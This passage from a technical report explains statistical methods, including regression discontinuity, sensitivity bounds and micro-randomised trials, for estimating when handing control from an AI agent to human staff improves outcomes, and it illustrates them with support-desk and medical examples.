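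The human's answers are still missing for every case the machine kept. We can therefore evaluate any rule that defers only some of the cases the old rule deferred, such as a cutoff of 0.8 in the ticket example, but not one that defers more. A system that keeps adjusting its own cutoff has this problem continually. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies such a system, which learns from human feedback but gets it only on the cases it defers.

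Palomba and colleagues also prove that the gain in system accuracy equals the deferred share times the effect on deferred cases:

accuracy of the system − accuracy of the machine alone = (n₁/n) · τ̂

On cases that aren't deferred, the system gives the machine's answer, so those cases cancel in the subtraction. Only the n₁ deferred cases remain, and dividing their total by n instead of n₁ gives the factor n₁/n. An auditor can calculate the effect from the two accuracies and the number of deferrals, without seeing the individual predictions.

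The table gives their results for Asymmetric SoftMax, the most accurate method on the synthetic data. The machine alone was right 68.9% of the time. The products don't exactly match the gains because the shares are targets that the test data met only approximately.

| Share deferred | Effect on deferred cases | System accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.772 | 0.083 |
| 60% | 0.353 | 0.900 | 0.211 |
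| 40% | 0.406 | 0.853 | 0.164 |
| 10% | 0.402 | 0.732 | 0.043 |

Deferring a tenth of cases greatly improves the results for those cases but raises overall accuracy only slightly. That overall gain is more useful for choosing a rule than the effect per deferral, although the paper criticises earlier work for looking only at accuracy, which does hide the effect per deferral. The overall gain is V(π) − V(π₀), the figure the finance director wanted, before staff costs. Someone who picked the rule with the largest effect per deferral would defer far fewer cases than the most accurate system does.

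The full experiments covered five datasets and seven ways of training a machine to defer. The results below are for the most accurate method on each dataset.

| Dataset | Test cases (approx.) | Effect, all cases deferred | Effect, a tenth deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.402 |
| cifar10h (everyday images) | 2,000 | 0.018 | 0.277 |
| hatespeech (posts) | 5,000 | 0.031 | 0.295 |
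| xray-airspace (chest X-rays) | 880 | 0.039 | 0.179 |
| galaxyzoo (galaxy shapes) | 2,000 | −0.100 | 0.096 |

The paper's main text gives 0.417, but its detailed results give 0.402. On galaxyzoo, deferring to the human lowered accuracy unless the machine kept at least 70% of cases, and the gains beyond that point were not statistically significant. The human was one volunteer picked at random from 30, and the correct answer was the majority view of all 30. A single volunteer agreed with the majority 74% of the time, while the machine agreed with it 84% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained astronomer would have done.

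A large effect can also come from an inaccurate machine. On the X-rays, Asymmetric SoftMax had an effect of 0.887 when it deferred least, because its machine alone was right only 51% of the time, compared with about 84% for most of the others.

Since the effect of deferral is known case by case, we can average it over any group of deferred cases. On the X-rays, with a fifth of cases deferred, the average effect was 0.262 for men and 0.145 for women, and only the men's figure was statistically significant. The difference of 0.117 between the groups could well be chance, because the reported p-values imply that its standard error is about 0.07. Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones is therefore too strong.

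### The jump at the cutoff

Often nobody can find out what the machine would have answered. Running it may cost money or have side effects, or its owner may refuse to show an auditor the predictions it didn't use. Palomba and colleagues then turn to *regression discontinuity*, a method that dates from 1960. It compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below:

τ_RD = (average result just above the cutoff) − (average result just below it)

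In the ticket example, staff succeed at 66% of tickets at the 0.7 threshold and the machine succeeds at 60% of tickets just below it, so the jump is 6 points. Comparing all staff tickets with all machine tickets gives −14.5 points, because staff get the harder ones.

The method assumes *continuity*, meaning that each agent's success rate would not jump at the cutoff if that agent handled tickets on both sides of it. A ticket at 0.701 is then nearly the same as one at 0.699, except for who handled it. The estimated 6-point jump applies only at the cutoff. The average effect is 10.5 points across all 300 tickets that staff took, and 3 points across the 200 that a cutoff of 0.5 would add. Applying the 6-point estimate to those 200 would predict twelve extra successes instead of the correct six.

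Few tickets fall exactly at the cutoff, so the analyst must use a window around it. Between 0.6 and 0.8 there are 100 tickets on each side of the cutoff. The two averages differ by 2.5 points instead of 6, because the tickets on the staff's side are still harder. The standard remedy is to fit a line on each side and compare the two lines at the cutoff. This removes the bias but leaves a standard error of almost 14 points. Detecting a 6-point jump reliably with that window would take a log of roughly 40,000 tickets.

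Continuity fails if something other than the controller changes at the cutoff. For example, a company might send a voucher to every customer whose ticket is deferred, and the vouchers' effect would then be mistaken for the effect of staff skill. In *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022) consider precise manipulation of the score the most important threat. If customers learn that typing "cancel my account" pushes their score just over the cutoff, the tickets above it come from more determined customers than the tickets below it.

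Palomba and colleagues also worry that experts may try harder on cases they know the machine deferred. If staff would do the same on future deferred tickets, the extra effort is part of the effect of deferring. It biases the estimate only if we want to know how well staff perform when they don't know the machine has deferred.

No test can confirm continuity, because nobody sees the machine's results above the cutoff or the human's below it. Several checks can count against it:

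- **Score density.** A pile-up of cases on one side of the cutoff suggests that somebody is steering the score.
- **Earlier features.** Facts fixed before the handover, such as the value of the order, should not jump.
- **Placebo cutoffs.** There should be no jump at a score where control didn't change hands.

Most of the checks on the hate-speech and image data found nothing wrong. On galaxyzoo, the scores bunched around one value, so the density test failed at most cutoffs and there were significant jumps at placebo cutoffs. The density test also failed for the X-rays near the most accurate cutoffs. The paper's fourth check is weaker than it looks because it tested for a jump in an outcome assigned by coin toss. This can expose a faulty estimator, but it can't detect whether the cases on either side of the cutoff differ.

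On the synthetic data, the cutoff estimates were, as expected, negative where the system deferred too much (−0.356 with 80% of cases deferred), positive where it deferred too little (0.485 with 40%), and not significant near the most accurate cutoff. The estimates on the four real datasets were mostly inconclusive, with only 13 of 243 significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. Ten of those 13 were on galaxyzoo, where the checks had failed. For the X-rays with 20% of cases deferred, the cutoff estimate was 0.077 (p = 0.33), although the machine's stored answers showed a clear effect of 0.209 across all deferred cases.

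### Adding a little randomness

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. It defines a classifier's *counterfactual score* as the average score it would have had if it had been made to answer everything, and treats the withheld answers as missing data. If the classifier declines at random, with a probability that depends on the input but never reaches 1, there are some answers for every kind of input, and a doubly robust method can estimate the score. If it always declines on some inputs, it could be arbitrarily bad at them and we couldn't tell from the data.

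In a simulation with 2,000 inputs, two classifiers had accuracies of 86% and 81% on the inputs they classified, but 86% and 74% on all inputs. The doubly robust 95% intervals for the difference in accuracy on all inputs missed the true value 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals from a regression alone missed it 91% of the time, even with a flexible model.

A fixed cutoff can seem harmless, as it did in a test on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. Two classifiers made identical predictions but declined to predict when their confidence fell below different cutoffs, 0.8 and 0.5, with no randomness. The interval for the difference in their scores still contained the true value of zero. Choe and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the two declined on similar images and their hidden scores on those images were also similar.

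Palomba and colleagues object that random abstention is impractical, and possibly unethical, for systems that defer to people, since nobody sends cases to an expert at random. This is a fair objection to acting on a random choice in a hospital, but an evaluator could score the machine's answers without anyone acting on them. Choe and colleagues propose that regulators make vendors reveal those answers for an agreed fraction of the cases the machine would have declined. The revealed answers would be a sample of the kind of stored predictions that Palomba and colleagues use themselves.

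Where an answer has to be acted on to be judged, it's possible to randomise only near the cutoff, where the choice is closest. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) analyses this compromise. If a coin toss assigned the tickets between 0.6 and 0.8, the standard error of the estimated effect would be 6.8 points, half that of regression discontinuity in the same window. The experiment would cost 1.5 successes per 1,000 tickets and no extra staff time, which is hard to call impractical for refunds. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) reports that, in a standard version of the design, precision keeps rising as the window widens. A fixed cutoff is the least informative choice and a full randomised trial the most. (Randomising at every step of an agent's run raises further questions.)

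Some scores are already partly random. A language model asked twice how confident it is may answer 0.68 and then 0.72, so with a threshold of 0.7, chance decides whether the human or the model handles the ticket. If the amount of noise is known and the noise is unrelated to the outcome, it can partly substitute for random assignment. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) uses known measurement error in the score this way, instead of assuming that expected outcomes vary continuously with the score at the threshold.

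### What agreement reveals within a run

Within a run, we can't learn from a shadow action how the customer would have replied to it, but the action is still informative, especially when the two agents agree.

Suppose a human takes over at step t and does exactly what the machine proposed. If the controller affects the future only through the recorded action, the run would have continued in the same way without the takeover. The step effect is then zero, apart from the costs of staff time and switching. So for the task outcome,

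step effect = P(the agents disagree) × (average effect where they disagree)

This has the same form as the accuracy identity. Agreed actions cancel just as the machine's own cases did.

Return to the 160 tangled points that staff took in the first support log, where they succeeded 96 times. With no further information, the machine might have succeeded at none of them or at all of them, so the effect of the takeovers could be anything from −40 to +60 points. Now suppose the log shows that the machine had proposed the same action at 80 of these points, of which 56 succeeded. The machine would have had those 56 successes too. At the other 80 points staff succeeded 40 times, and the machine's result could be anything from 0 to 80. The effect must therefore lie between −25 and +25 points. The range has shrunk from 100 points to 50, which is the share of disagreements. (The true effect in that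 example was 20.)

The agents tend to agree on easier cases, so it would be a mistake to narrow the range further by assuming that the machine does equally well where they disagree. Here the machine's proposals would have worked 70% of the time where staff agreed and 10% of the time where they didn't.

Agreement is harder to use when the human keeps control for several steps, because the two agents must agree at every step for the takeover to have made no difference. If they agree 90% of the time, independently at each step, they agree throughout a ten-step stretch only 35% of the time. After the first disagreement, the shadow actions are the machine's responses to situations the human's actions led to, not those it would have reached on its own. Suppose the machine would have refunded everything to the credit card, but the human splits the refund correctly and the conversation goes smoothly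 from there. The machine may agree with the human's other nine replies because the human has made them easy, which would give an agreement rate of 90% even though the one disagreement decided the outcome.

Disagreement between the human and the machine doesn't prove that switching control would change the outcome. If both choose at random between two equally good greetings, they will differ half the time with no effect on the outcome. Two draws from the same language model can also differ, so it's better to store the machine's action probabilities, or several draws, than a single proposal. With free text, someone also has to judge whether two replies amount to the same action.

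### Moving the cutoff within a run

Regression discontinuity needs changes too when the score can cross the line many times in one run. A takeover at step 3 alters the scores at steps 4 and 5, and so alters who controls them. Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, show that a log from a single cutoff can still reveal the effect of moving that cutoff slightly. Their method works like this:

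1. For every step, add up the results from that step to the end of the run. Separately, add up the takeovers from that step to the end.
2. Using the steps with scores near the cutoff, estimate the jump in each total by fitting a line on each side.
3. Divide the jump in results by the jump in takeovers.

Both totals can give less weight to later steps. Suppose a takeover near the cutoff raises a run's success rate by 10 points and, by leaving fewer problems to fix, prevents half a takeover later on average. The net increase is half a takeover, so the gain is 20 points per extra takeover. Lowering the cutoff slightly is then worthwhile if avoiding a takeover is worth less than a fifth of a success. Ignoring the prevented takeovers would put that limit at a tenth.

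In a simulation of repeated treatment over 12 periods, Ghosh and Wager found that the ordinary one-period jump was 1, while the effect per extra treatment was about 3. Their method relies on random variation in the scores near the cutoff and applies only to small changes in that cutoff, so it can't evaluate a move from 0.7 to 0.5.

The comparison at the cutoff also relies on the stable-agents assumption, so people must not react to the cutoff itself. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) shows how badly this can fail by reanalysing an experiment in Malawi that randomly offered some students a cash award for finishing in the top 15% of an exam. Regression discontinuity at the cutoff suggested that receiving the award improved later test scores. But having the target lowered scores by more than twice as much, possibly because it discouraged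 students who thought they couldn't reach it, so the overall effect at the cutoff was negative. Estimating the target's effect required an assumption about how students would have ranked in each group, and a comparison group with no target, which a log from one cutoff doesn't have. If drivers pay less attention because they expect the car to call them above 0.7, the jump at the cutoff doesn't measure that loss, because it affects runs on both sides.

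## What if the person taking over knew something the log omits?

A log from a fixed threshold shows exactly why control switched, but contains no case in which the other agent handled a similar score. If people instead take over on their own initiative, the log may contain many human and machine decisions at points that look alike, but it doesn't record why somebody took over at one point and not at another.

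Guo and colleagues' participants often left things out of their instructions, such as which brand of toothpaste they wanted, and noticed only when the agent went against the preference. That preference made them intervene and would have determined whether they were happy with the purchase, but it wasn't in the log before they intervened. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, give other examples. A judge learns things from dealing with the defendant and the lawyers, and a doctor may know of a family illness that isn't in the digital record. They doubt that anyone could turn everything relevant to such decisions into inputs for an algorithm.

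A fact missing from the log is a *hidden confounder* if it influenced both who took control and how the run turned out. It violates sequential exchangeability because, among runs with the same recorded history, the ones the human controlled are easier or harder than the ones the machine controlled.

### Two kinds of tangled point

Suppose another support desk has a log of 1,000 tangled points, all with the same recorded features. Half are recoverable, and the rest are nearly lost because the customer has already decided to dispute the charge with the bank. Staff listening in can often hear the difference, but nobody writes it down.

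| | Points | Chance of takeover | Human success | Machine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 500 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nearly lost | 500 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Staff take 450 recoverable points and 150 nearly lost ones, and succeed at 390 of the 600, a rate of 0.65. The machine keeps 50 recoverable points and 350 nearly lost ones, and succeeds at 60 of the 400, a rate of 0.15, so deferring to a human appears to raise the success rate by 0.50. But if each handled all 1,000 points, staff would succeed at 500 and the machine at 300, so the true average benefit is 0.20.

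Staff raised the success rate by 0.25 at the points where they took over. The other 0.25 of the apparent benefit comes from their choice of points, because the machine would have succeeded at 0.40 of those but succeeded at only 0.15 of the points left to it. Neither reweighting nor a fitted model can remove this error, because both treat points with the same recorded history as interchangeable. A larger log would make the estimate more precise, but the error would remain.

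The error can also go the other way. Suppose staff try to rescue the worst conversations, so they take over at 0.3 of the recoverable points and 0.9 of the nearly lost ones. They then succeed at 0.35 of the points they take over, and the machine succeeds at 0.45 of the points it keeps. Deferral appears to lower success by 0.10, although the true benefit is still 0.20. The toothpaste example is probably another case of this error. If people step in when the agent is about to buy the wrong brand, the agent is left with the purchases it was getting right.

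### Bounds that assume nothing about the hidden fact

We can still bound the effect of deferring without knowing why staff took over. They took over at 600 of the 1,000 points and succeeded at 390. We don't know how they would have done at the other 400, so their success rate over all 1,000 points could be anywhere from 0.39, if they had failed at all 400, to 0.79, if they had succeeded at all of them. The same reasoning puts the machine's rate between 0.06 and 0.66. The effect of deferring is therefore between 0.39 − 0.66 = −0.27 and 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73.

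Charles Manski published bounds of this type in 1990. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes them as free of strong assumptions but sometimes conservative. For a yes-or-no result, the range for the effect is always 1 wide, because the log records only one of the two possible results for each point. The range always includes zero, so these bounds alone cannot show whether deferring helps.

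The bounds are more useful for comparing a new rule with the logged one, whose success rate we know is 0.45. If staff took every tangled point, the rate would change by between −0.06 and +0.34, because only the 400 points that the machine kept would be reassigned. (The true change is +0.05.) A manager who can tolerate a drop of 0.06 might go ahead if staff have the time.

### Limiting what the hidden fact can do

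To get narrower bounds, we have to assume that the hidden fact had only a limited influence on who took over. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, expresses the limit as an odds ratio. If u is the hidden fact, h the recorded history and μ the logging rule, the model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [μ(H | h, u) / μ(M | h, u)] ÷ [μ(H | h) / μ(M | h)] ≤ Γ

Learning u can raise or lower the odds of a takeover by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

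In the example, staff take over at 60% of all points, so the odds of a takeover are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. At recoverable points the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9, six times the overall odds. At nearly lost points they are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, lower than the overall odds by a factor of 3.5. Γ must therefore be at least 6 to cover the example.

By Bayes' rule, a limit on the takeover odds is also a limit on how far results could differ between the points that staff took and those they left. If staff succeed at a share p of the points they take, their success rate q at the others must satisfy

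p/Γ ≤ q ≤ Γp and (1 − p)/Γ ≤ 1 − q ≤ Γ(1 − p)

With p = 0.65 and Γ = 6, q is between 0.108 and 0.942. Adding 0.4q to the observed 0.39 gives an overall human success rate between 0.433 and 0.767. The same calculation for the machine, with other values of Γ, gives the following table.

| Γ | Human success | Machine success | Effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.520 to 0.720 | 0.105 to 0.240 | 0.280 to 0.615 |
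| 3 | 0.477 to 0.743 | 0.090 to 0.330 | 0.147 to 0.653 |
| 6 | 0.433 to 0.767 | 0.075 to 0.575 | −0.142 to 0.692 |
| No limit | 0.390 to 0.790 | 0.060 to 0.660 | −0.270 to 0.730 |

Assuming less confounding tightens the bounds but makes them more likely to miss the true effect, which is 0.20 in the example. The bounds exclude it at Γ = 2 but include it at Γ = 3, even though the example's confounding requires Γ = 6. This is because the bounds allow for the worst possible hidden fact, and the actual one only weakly predicts success.

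Analysts often report the value of Γ at which their conclusion fails, which statisticians call the *design sensitivity*. Here the lower limit of the effect reaches zero at Γ = 4.33. Anyone who concludes from the log that deferring helps is therefore assuming that nothing unrecorded changed the odds of a takeover by more than a factor of 4.33. In this example something unrecorded changed them by more than that, so the log doesn't establish the conclusion, even though it is true.

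The log can't supply the right Γ either. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions, and recorded facts can provide a rough comparison. In the report's first support log, staff took over at 0.24 of all points and 0.8 of tangled ones, so if the log had omitted which points were tangled, Γ would have had to be about 12.7. A hidden fact may have less influence, but a manager who assumes Γ = 1.5 should be able to explain why everything staff hear on the phone affects their decisions to take over so much less than tangled points do.

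The way we compute the bounds also matters. At Γ = 6, the correct importance weight for a human success could be anywhere from 1.11 to 5. Giving every success a weight of 5 would make the human success rate 0.39 × 5 = 1.95, which is impossible. The weights have to add up to the right total, so raising the weight of every success means lowering the weight of the failures, and that brings the upper limit down to 0.767. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends this *normalisation constraint* to several decisions, each with its own limit on confounding. For two decisions, Tan proves that any pattern of hidden bias that satisfies the constraints is compatible with the observed data, so collecting more of the same data can't show which pattern is the true one.

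### How small biases multiply over a run

A limit that seems mild for one decision can be useless for a sequence of twenty. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which who has control doesn't affect the outcome. At the support desk, this would mean that half the customers are patient, half are not, and a conversation succeeds if and only if the customer is patient. Staff slightly prefer patient customers, so at each step they take over with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) if the customer is patient and 1/(1 + √Γ) if not. For Γ = 2, that is 59% and 41%.

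Among runs in which a human took every step, patient customers then outnumber impatient ones by Γ^(T/2) to 1, where T is the number of steps. An analyst who assumes there is no hidden confounding will get these estimates for all-human control, even from an unlimited log:

| Decision points | Estimated success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 50% |
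| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

One takeover is weak evidence that the customer is patient, but twenty in a row are overwhelming because the odds multiply at every step. The bias in the odds therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden facts can affect every decision.

They get useful bounds by assuming that a hidden fact influenced only one decision, at a known step. If only the first takeover in the example depended on patience, the estimate would be 58.6% however long the conversation lasted. The hidden fact may still affect everything that happens afterwards, but it can influence later choices of controller only through what the log records. The assumption would suit a desk where a supervisor listens to the start of a call and decides who takes it, and software makes all later handovers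 from logged fields. It wouldn't suit a desk where staff can step in at any time.

The assumption also makes the bounds practical to compute. For each possible choice at the confounded step, the method fits one regression that weights results Γ times as heavily when they fall below the fitted value as when they fall above it. This lowers the fitted value to the worst average the assumption allows. The natural alternative would need a separate regression for every possible sequence of later choices.

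For a yes-or-no result, the regression divides the odds of success by Γ. But this Γ compares any two hidden states, whereas Tan's compares one hidden state with the average, so values of Γ from different papers may not be comparable. In the tangled-point example, this Γ would have to be 9/0.43 = 21 instead of 6, and the finding that deferring helps would hold until Γ reached about 10.5 instead of 4.33.

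### Sepsis and autism

Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on two simulated medical problems. The sepsis simulator follows a patient for up to five steps, until discharge (scored +1) or death (scored −1). They compared policies that gave antibiotics at the start with policies that withheld them, and all the policies made the best available choices after that. In the logged data, doctors were more likely to give antibiotics to patients who were going to do better for unrecorded reasons. With a true Γ of 5, doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of those patients and 31% of the others.

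Antibiotics did help, but ordinary estimates overstated how much. The new bounds could confirm that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, just enough to cover the true value. A simpler bound, which divides the weight of every good result by Γ and multiplies the weight of every bad one by Γ, could no longer confirm this once Γ reached 1.75.

The autism study measures how much minimally verbal children speak, and it has two treatment decisions, one at the start and one at week 12. One policy uses a speech-generating device throughout. The other starts with language therapy and adds the device at week 12 for children who respond slowly. The first decision was random, but at week 12 the simulated clinicians had some information, not in the log, about which children the device would help.

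The group tried two versions of this study, both with a true Γ of 2. In one, the adaptive policy was worse, but the ordinary estimate made it look better. The bounds at Γ = 2 showed that hidden information could explain the whole apparent advantage. In the other, the adaptive policy was better, and the bounds confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2. In a further test with no confounding, the new bounds supported the right conclusion up to Γ = 2.78, and the simpler ones up to Γ = 1.32.

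These are fair tests of the calculation, but the group added hidden confounding to only one decision in each of two existing simulators, so we can't tell from them how often real confounding is limited to one decision. The method also needs good overlap, and the group found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps. Extending it to even two to five confounded decisions would require a different kind of optimisation.

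### Passing facts and lasting ones

Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, argues that some researchers had found usable bounds for long runs while Namkoong and colleagues had not because they made different assumptions about how long a hidden fact lasts. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes, roughly, that hidden facts don't depend on earlier steps, and warns that without some such restriction bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative". A crackle on the phone line that makes a supervisor take over for one reply might fit this assumption, but a customer's temper doesn't because it lasts the whole conversation.

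If hidden facts are drawn afresh at every step, twenty takeovers in a row no longer reveal anything about the next customer reply. Bruns-Smith's method then works backward through the run, as in fitted Q-evaluation, using the worst case at each step. In one small test problem, a new policy had an estimated value of −0.36, compared with about −0.50 for the logged one. With hidden confounding allowed only at the first step, his lower limit for the new policy was −0.41, which still favoured it. The limit from Namkoong and colleagues' method was −2.39. Bruns-Smith attributes the gap to the assumption of fresh draws, but some of it may arise because the two methods also estimate values differently.

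Even short-lived facts missing from the log cause errors that add up over a run. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, construct two environments that produce identical logs but give the same new policy different values. The difference grows in proportion to the length of the run, and a larger log does not reduce it.

Kausik and colleagues prove that a lasting hidden fact can make fitted Q-evaluation badly wrong even if the logging rule ignored it. Suppose software assigned control by coin toss and the regression uses only the customer's latest message. Earlier messages contain clues to the customer's temper, so the latest one doesn't fully describe the state. Bruns-Smith notes that importance weights don't have this problem when the logging rule ignores the hidden fact. A regression on the whole recorded history also avoids it,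 but needs more data.

If the omitted fact stays the same throughout a run, it can sometimes be recovered. Kausik and colleagues group runs by how they unfold, then evaluate the policy within each group. With enough data, this gives the right value rather than a range. But the runs have to be long enough to show which group they belong to, and a support conversation with four exchanges may be too short.

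### The same information as a reason to defer

A human's private information makes the log harder to analyze, but it may also be the reason to hand control to that person. Gao and Yin (2025) design deferral rules for this situation in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*. Their log comes from humans making single decisions alone, so the hidden information affects which action people chose, not when they took over.

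In one example, restated here so that higher is better, there are two treatments for cases that look the same in the log. Treatment A is worth 2 in half the cases, and treatment B is worth 1 in the other half. Otherwise, each is worth 0. Humans can partly tell the cases apart and choose the better treatment 80% of the time, for an average of 1.2. A machine that can't tell them apart would do best by always choosing A, for an average of 1.0. But A averages 1.6 in the log because humans mostly gave it to the patients it suited. An analyst who ignores the hidden information would expect the machine to average 1.6 and replace the humans with it, lowering the actual average from 1.2 to 1.0.

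Gao and Yin use the marginal sensitivity model to avoid this. With Γ = 4, the lowest value for always choosing A that fits the log is 1.0. This is less than 1.2, so their rule keeps the human. (Their highest value, 4, ignores the normalisation constraint and is impossible, since no case is worth more than 2. Their actual estimator does normalise the weights.)

The full method gives each logged case a range of possible weights. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the proposed human-machine team look worst, adjusts both the machine's policy and the deferral rule to improve that worst case, and repeats. If the worst-case result beats humans alone or a given machine policy, the team should actually be better, provided the true Γ is no larger than the assumed one and the log is large enough.

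The experiments compared this with humans alone, machines alone and deferral rules that ignore hidden confounding:

- **Synthetic data.** The true Γ was about 12. The robust team beat the simulated humans when the assumed Γ was close to that, whereas a robust machine alone almost never did.
- **Loans and strokes.** These used real applicants and patients but simulated decision makers, two with Γ = 1.1 and one with Γ = 2.7. Human time had a cost of 0.1 per case. The robust team did best when the assumed values were right. Assuming too much confounding reduced the gains but didn't eliminate them.
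- **Text labelling.** Five real people had marked sentences as scientific or not. The group created confounding by deleting some of the best and worst results. The robust methods again did best over a wide range of assumed Γ.

A variant that sent each case to a particular person did even better when the simulated humans had different amounts of private information. However, the benefit of calling on them was built into the synthetic data, because the hidden fact was which treatment would work better for that case, and the simulated humans leaned toward the right one. The results show that the method can preserve a human advantage where one exists, but not how often real people have one. Unrecorded information can also make human decisions worse, as when a loan officer is swayed by an applicant's accent.

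Gao and Yin also prove that a case should go to the human whenever the human's expected result with the hidden information, minus the cost of the human's time, is better than the machine's expected result without that information. The human can therefore be the better choice even when the machine makes perfect use of everything in the log.

The same is true of deciding *when* to take over. If the staff time for one takeover at the 1,000 tangled points from earlier is worth a fifth of a success, software that can't distinguish the points gets a net value of 0.30 whether it defers at all of them (0.50 − 0.20) or none. Leaving the decision to staff gives 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.33, because they mostly pick the points where they can help. We don't need exchangeability to estimate this value, since it's the average net value in the log. But hidden confounding prevents a reliable comparison with rules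 that would replace the staff's judgement.

*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) shows that human judgement can remain useful even after a perfect experiment. Suppose a randomised trial had established that staff would succeed at 0.50 of all tangled points. We know that staff choose to take over at 0.6 of these points and succeed at 0.65 of those, so they would succeed at (0.50 − 0.6 × 0.65)/0.4 = 0.275 of the points they leave alone. The machine succeeds at 0.15 of those points, so a takeover there would add only 0.125. A similar calculation gives a gain of 0.25 at the points staff choose. The trial alone would give only the average gain, 0.20, without using staff's wish to take over as evidence that a takeover will help.

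For longer runs, Laurendeau and colleagues propose leaving decisions to people at first, while much of what they know is unrecorded, and handing over to an algorithm later. The best rule of this kind performs at least as well on average as either the people or the best rule based on recorded facts. They cite a trial of anticoagulant drugs in which doctors chose the early doses for 79% of the patients in the computer group. Blood test results in that group were closer to target than in the group that doctors treated throughout. But the trial had no group in which the computer chose the early doses for every patient, so it doesn't show that the doctors' early involvement helped.

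### What a record of reasons can repair

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with wide sensitivity bounds until someone has collected data that resolves the confounding. Such data could come from a form on which staff say why they took over, although the form's value depends heavily on when and where they fill it in.

Suppose staff mark each of their 600 takeovers as recoverable or nearly lost, and this captures everything relevant that they knew. We then learn that they succeed at 0.8 of the recoverable points and 0.2 of the others. But they don't mark the points they leave to the machine, so we don't know how many of those were recoverable. If they had taken over there, their success rate could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, which puts the overall human rate between 0.47 and 0.71. The machine's overall rate could still be anywhere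 from 0.06 to 0.66. The effect of deferring is therefore between −0.19 and 0.65, a range only slightly narrower than the assumption-free one of −0.27 to 0.73.

If staff made the same assessment at every tangled point, including those they left alone, we could compare the agents separately at recoverable and nearly lost points. The benefit is 0.3 at recoverable points and 0.1 at nearly lost ones, which averages to the correct 0.20. Assessing every point takes staff time, but assessing a random sample of the machine's points would also work.

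The assessments have to be accurate, though. If one in five is wrong at random, adjusting for them reduces the estimated benefit only from 0.50 to 0.43, so three quarters of the error remains. Staff who act on a hunch may not be able to describe it more accurately than that. They should also record their assessment before they know the result, since someone who has just failed to save a conversation may well describe it as hopeless. Guo and colleagues collected their participants' explanations after the tasks, which makes them risky to use for adjusting an estimate, though they are still good evidence of the kinds of reasons people have.

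Another option is to ask staff at each step whether they would take over if they could. Laurendeau and colleagues expect these answers to be unreliable when an algorithm makes the decision anyway, because people have little incentive to think about a choice they can't enforce, particularly after the algorithm has overruled them several times. Staff answer more honestly if they have a button that actually transfers control, but then control again depends on what they know.

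Some reasons point to facts that software could record for every run. If staff often write "customer mentioned their bank", a transcript search can find such mentions in the machine's conversations too, including old ones. If they write "sounded resigned", the desk would have to start keeping audio. If adding such a field changes the estimate a lot, that suggests earlier estimates were confounded. Little or no change is weaker evidence that they were sound, because staff may have been reacting to something else. Only assigning control at random removes the need to list everything staff might have known.

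## What does randomising the switch within a run reveal?

Suppose software had tossed a fair coin to assign each of the 1,000 tangled points to staff or the machine, instead of letting staff choose based on what they heard on the phone. Staff and the machine would each have received about 250 recoverable points and 250 nearly lost ones, because the calls could not have influenced the coin. The difference between their success rates would estimate the true benefit of 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.03.

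In a longer run, the software can toss a new coin at every decision point. Sawarni and colleagues set out this design for AI agents. At each point the software does four things:

1. It checks that the point is eligible, using criteria fixed in advance.
2. It records the history so far, including the action the agent proposes.
3. It draws the controller, or some other intervention such as a review, with a known probability that may depend on that history.
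4. It carries out the result of the draw and lets the run continue to the next point.

The agent's proposed action has to be recorded before the random draw that decides whether a reviewer sees it. A reviewer may replace a proposed cancellation with a question to the customer. If an analyst sorted the calls by what the agent finally did, the review would have moved some of them into another group, and the comparison would no longer be between like cases.

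Randomising the switch guarantees sequential exchangeability, as well as overlap wherever the switching probability is strictly between 0 and 1. It does not make the stable-agents assumption any more likely to hold.

### Trials with hundreds of draws per person

Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) proposed this design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* for mobile health apps that prompt people when a prompt might help. An ordinary trial assigns each person once, so it can show whether the whole app works but not when a prompt is worth sending. Their own trial, HeartSteps, encouraged inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app drew at random whether to send a suggestion, for 210 draws per person. Because each person can be compared with themselves at other times, the trial needs far fewer participants than a traditional factorial experiment. The draw can also have more than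 two outcomes. The trial in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* draws one of three reminders at each mealtime, and a support desk could draw among the machine, a junior colleague and a senior one.

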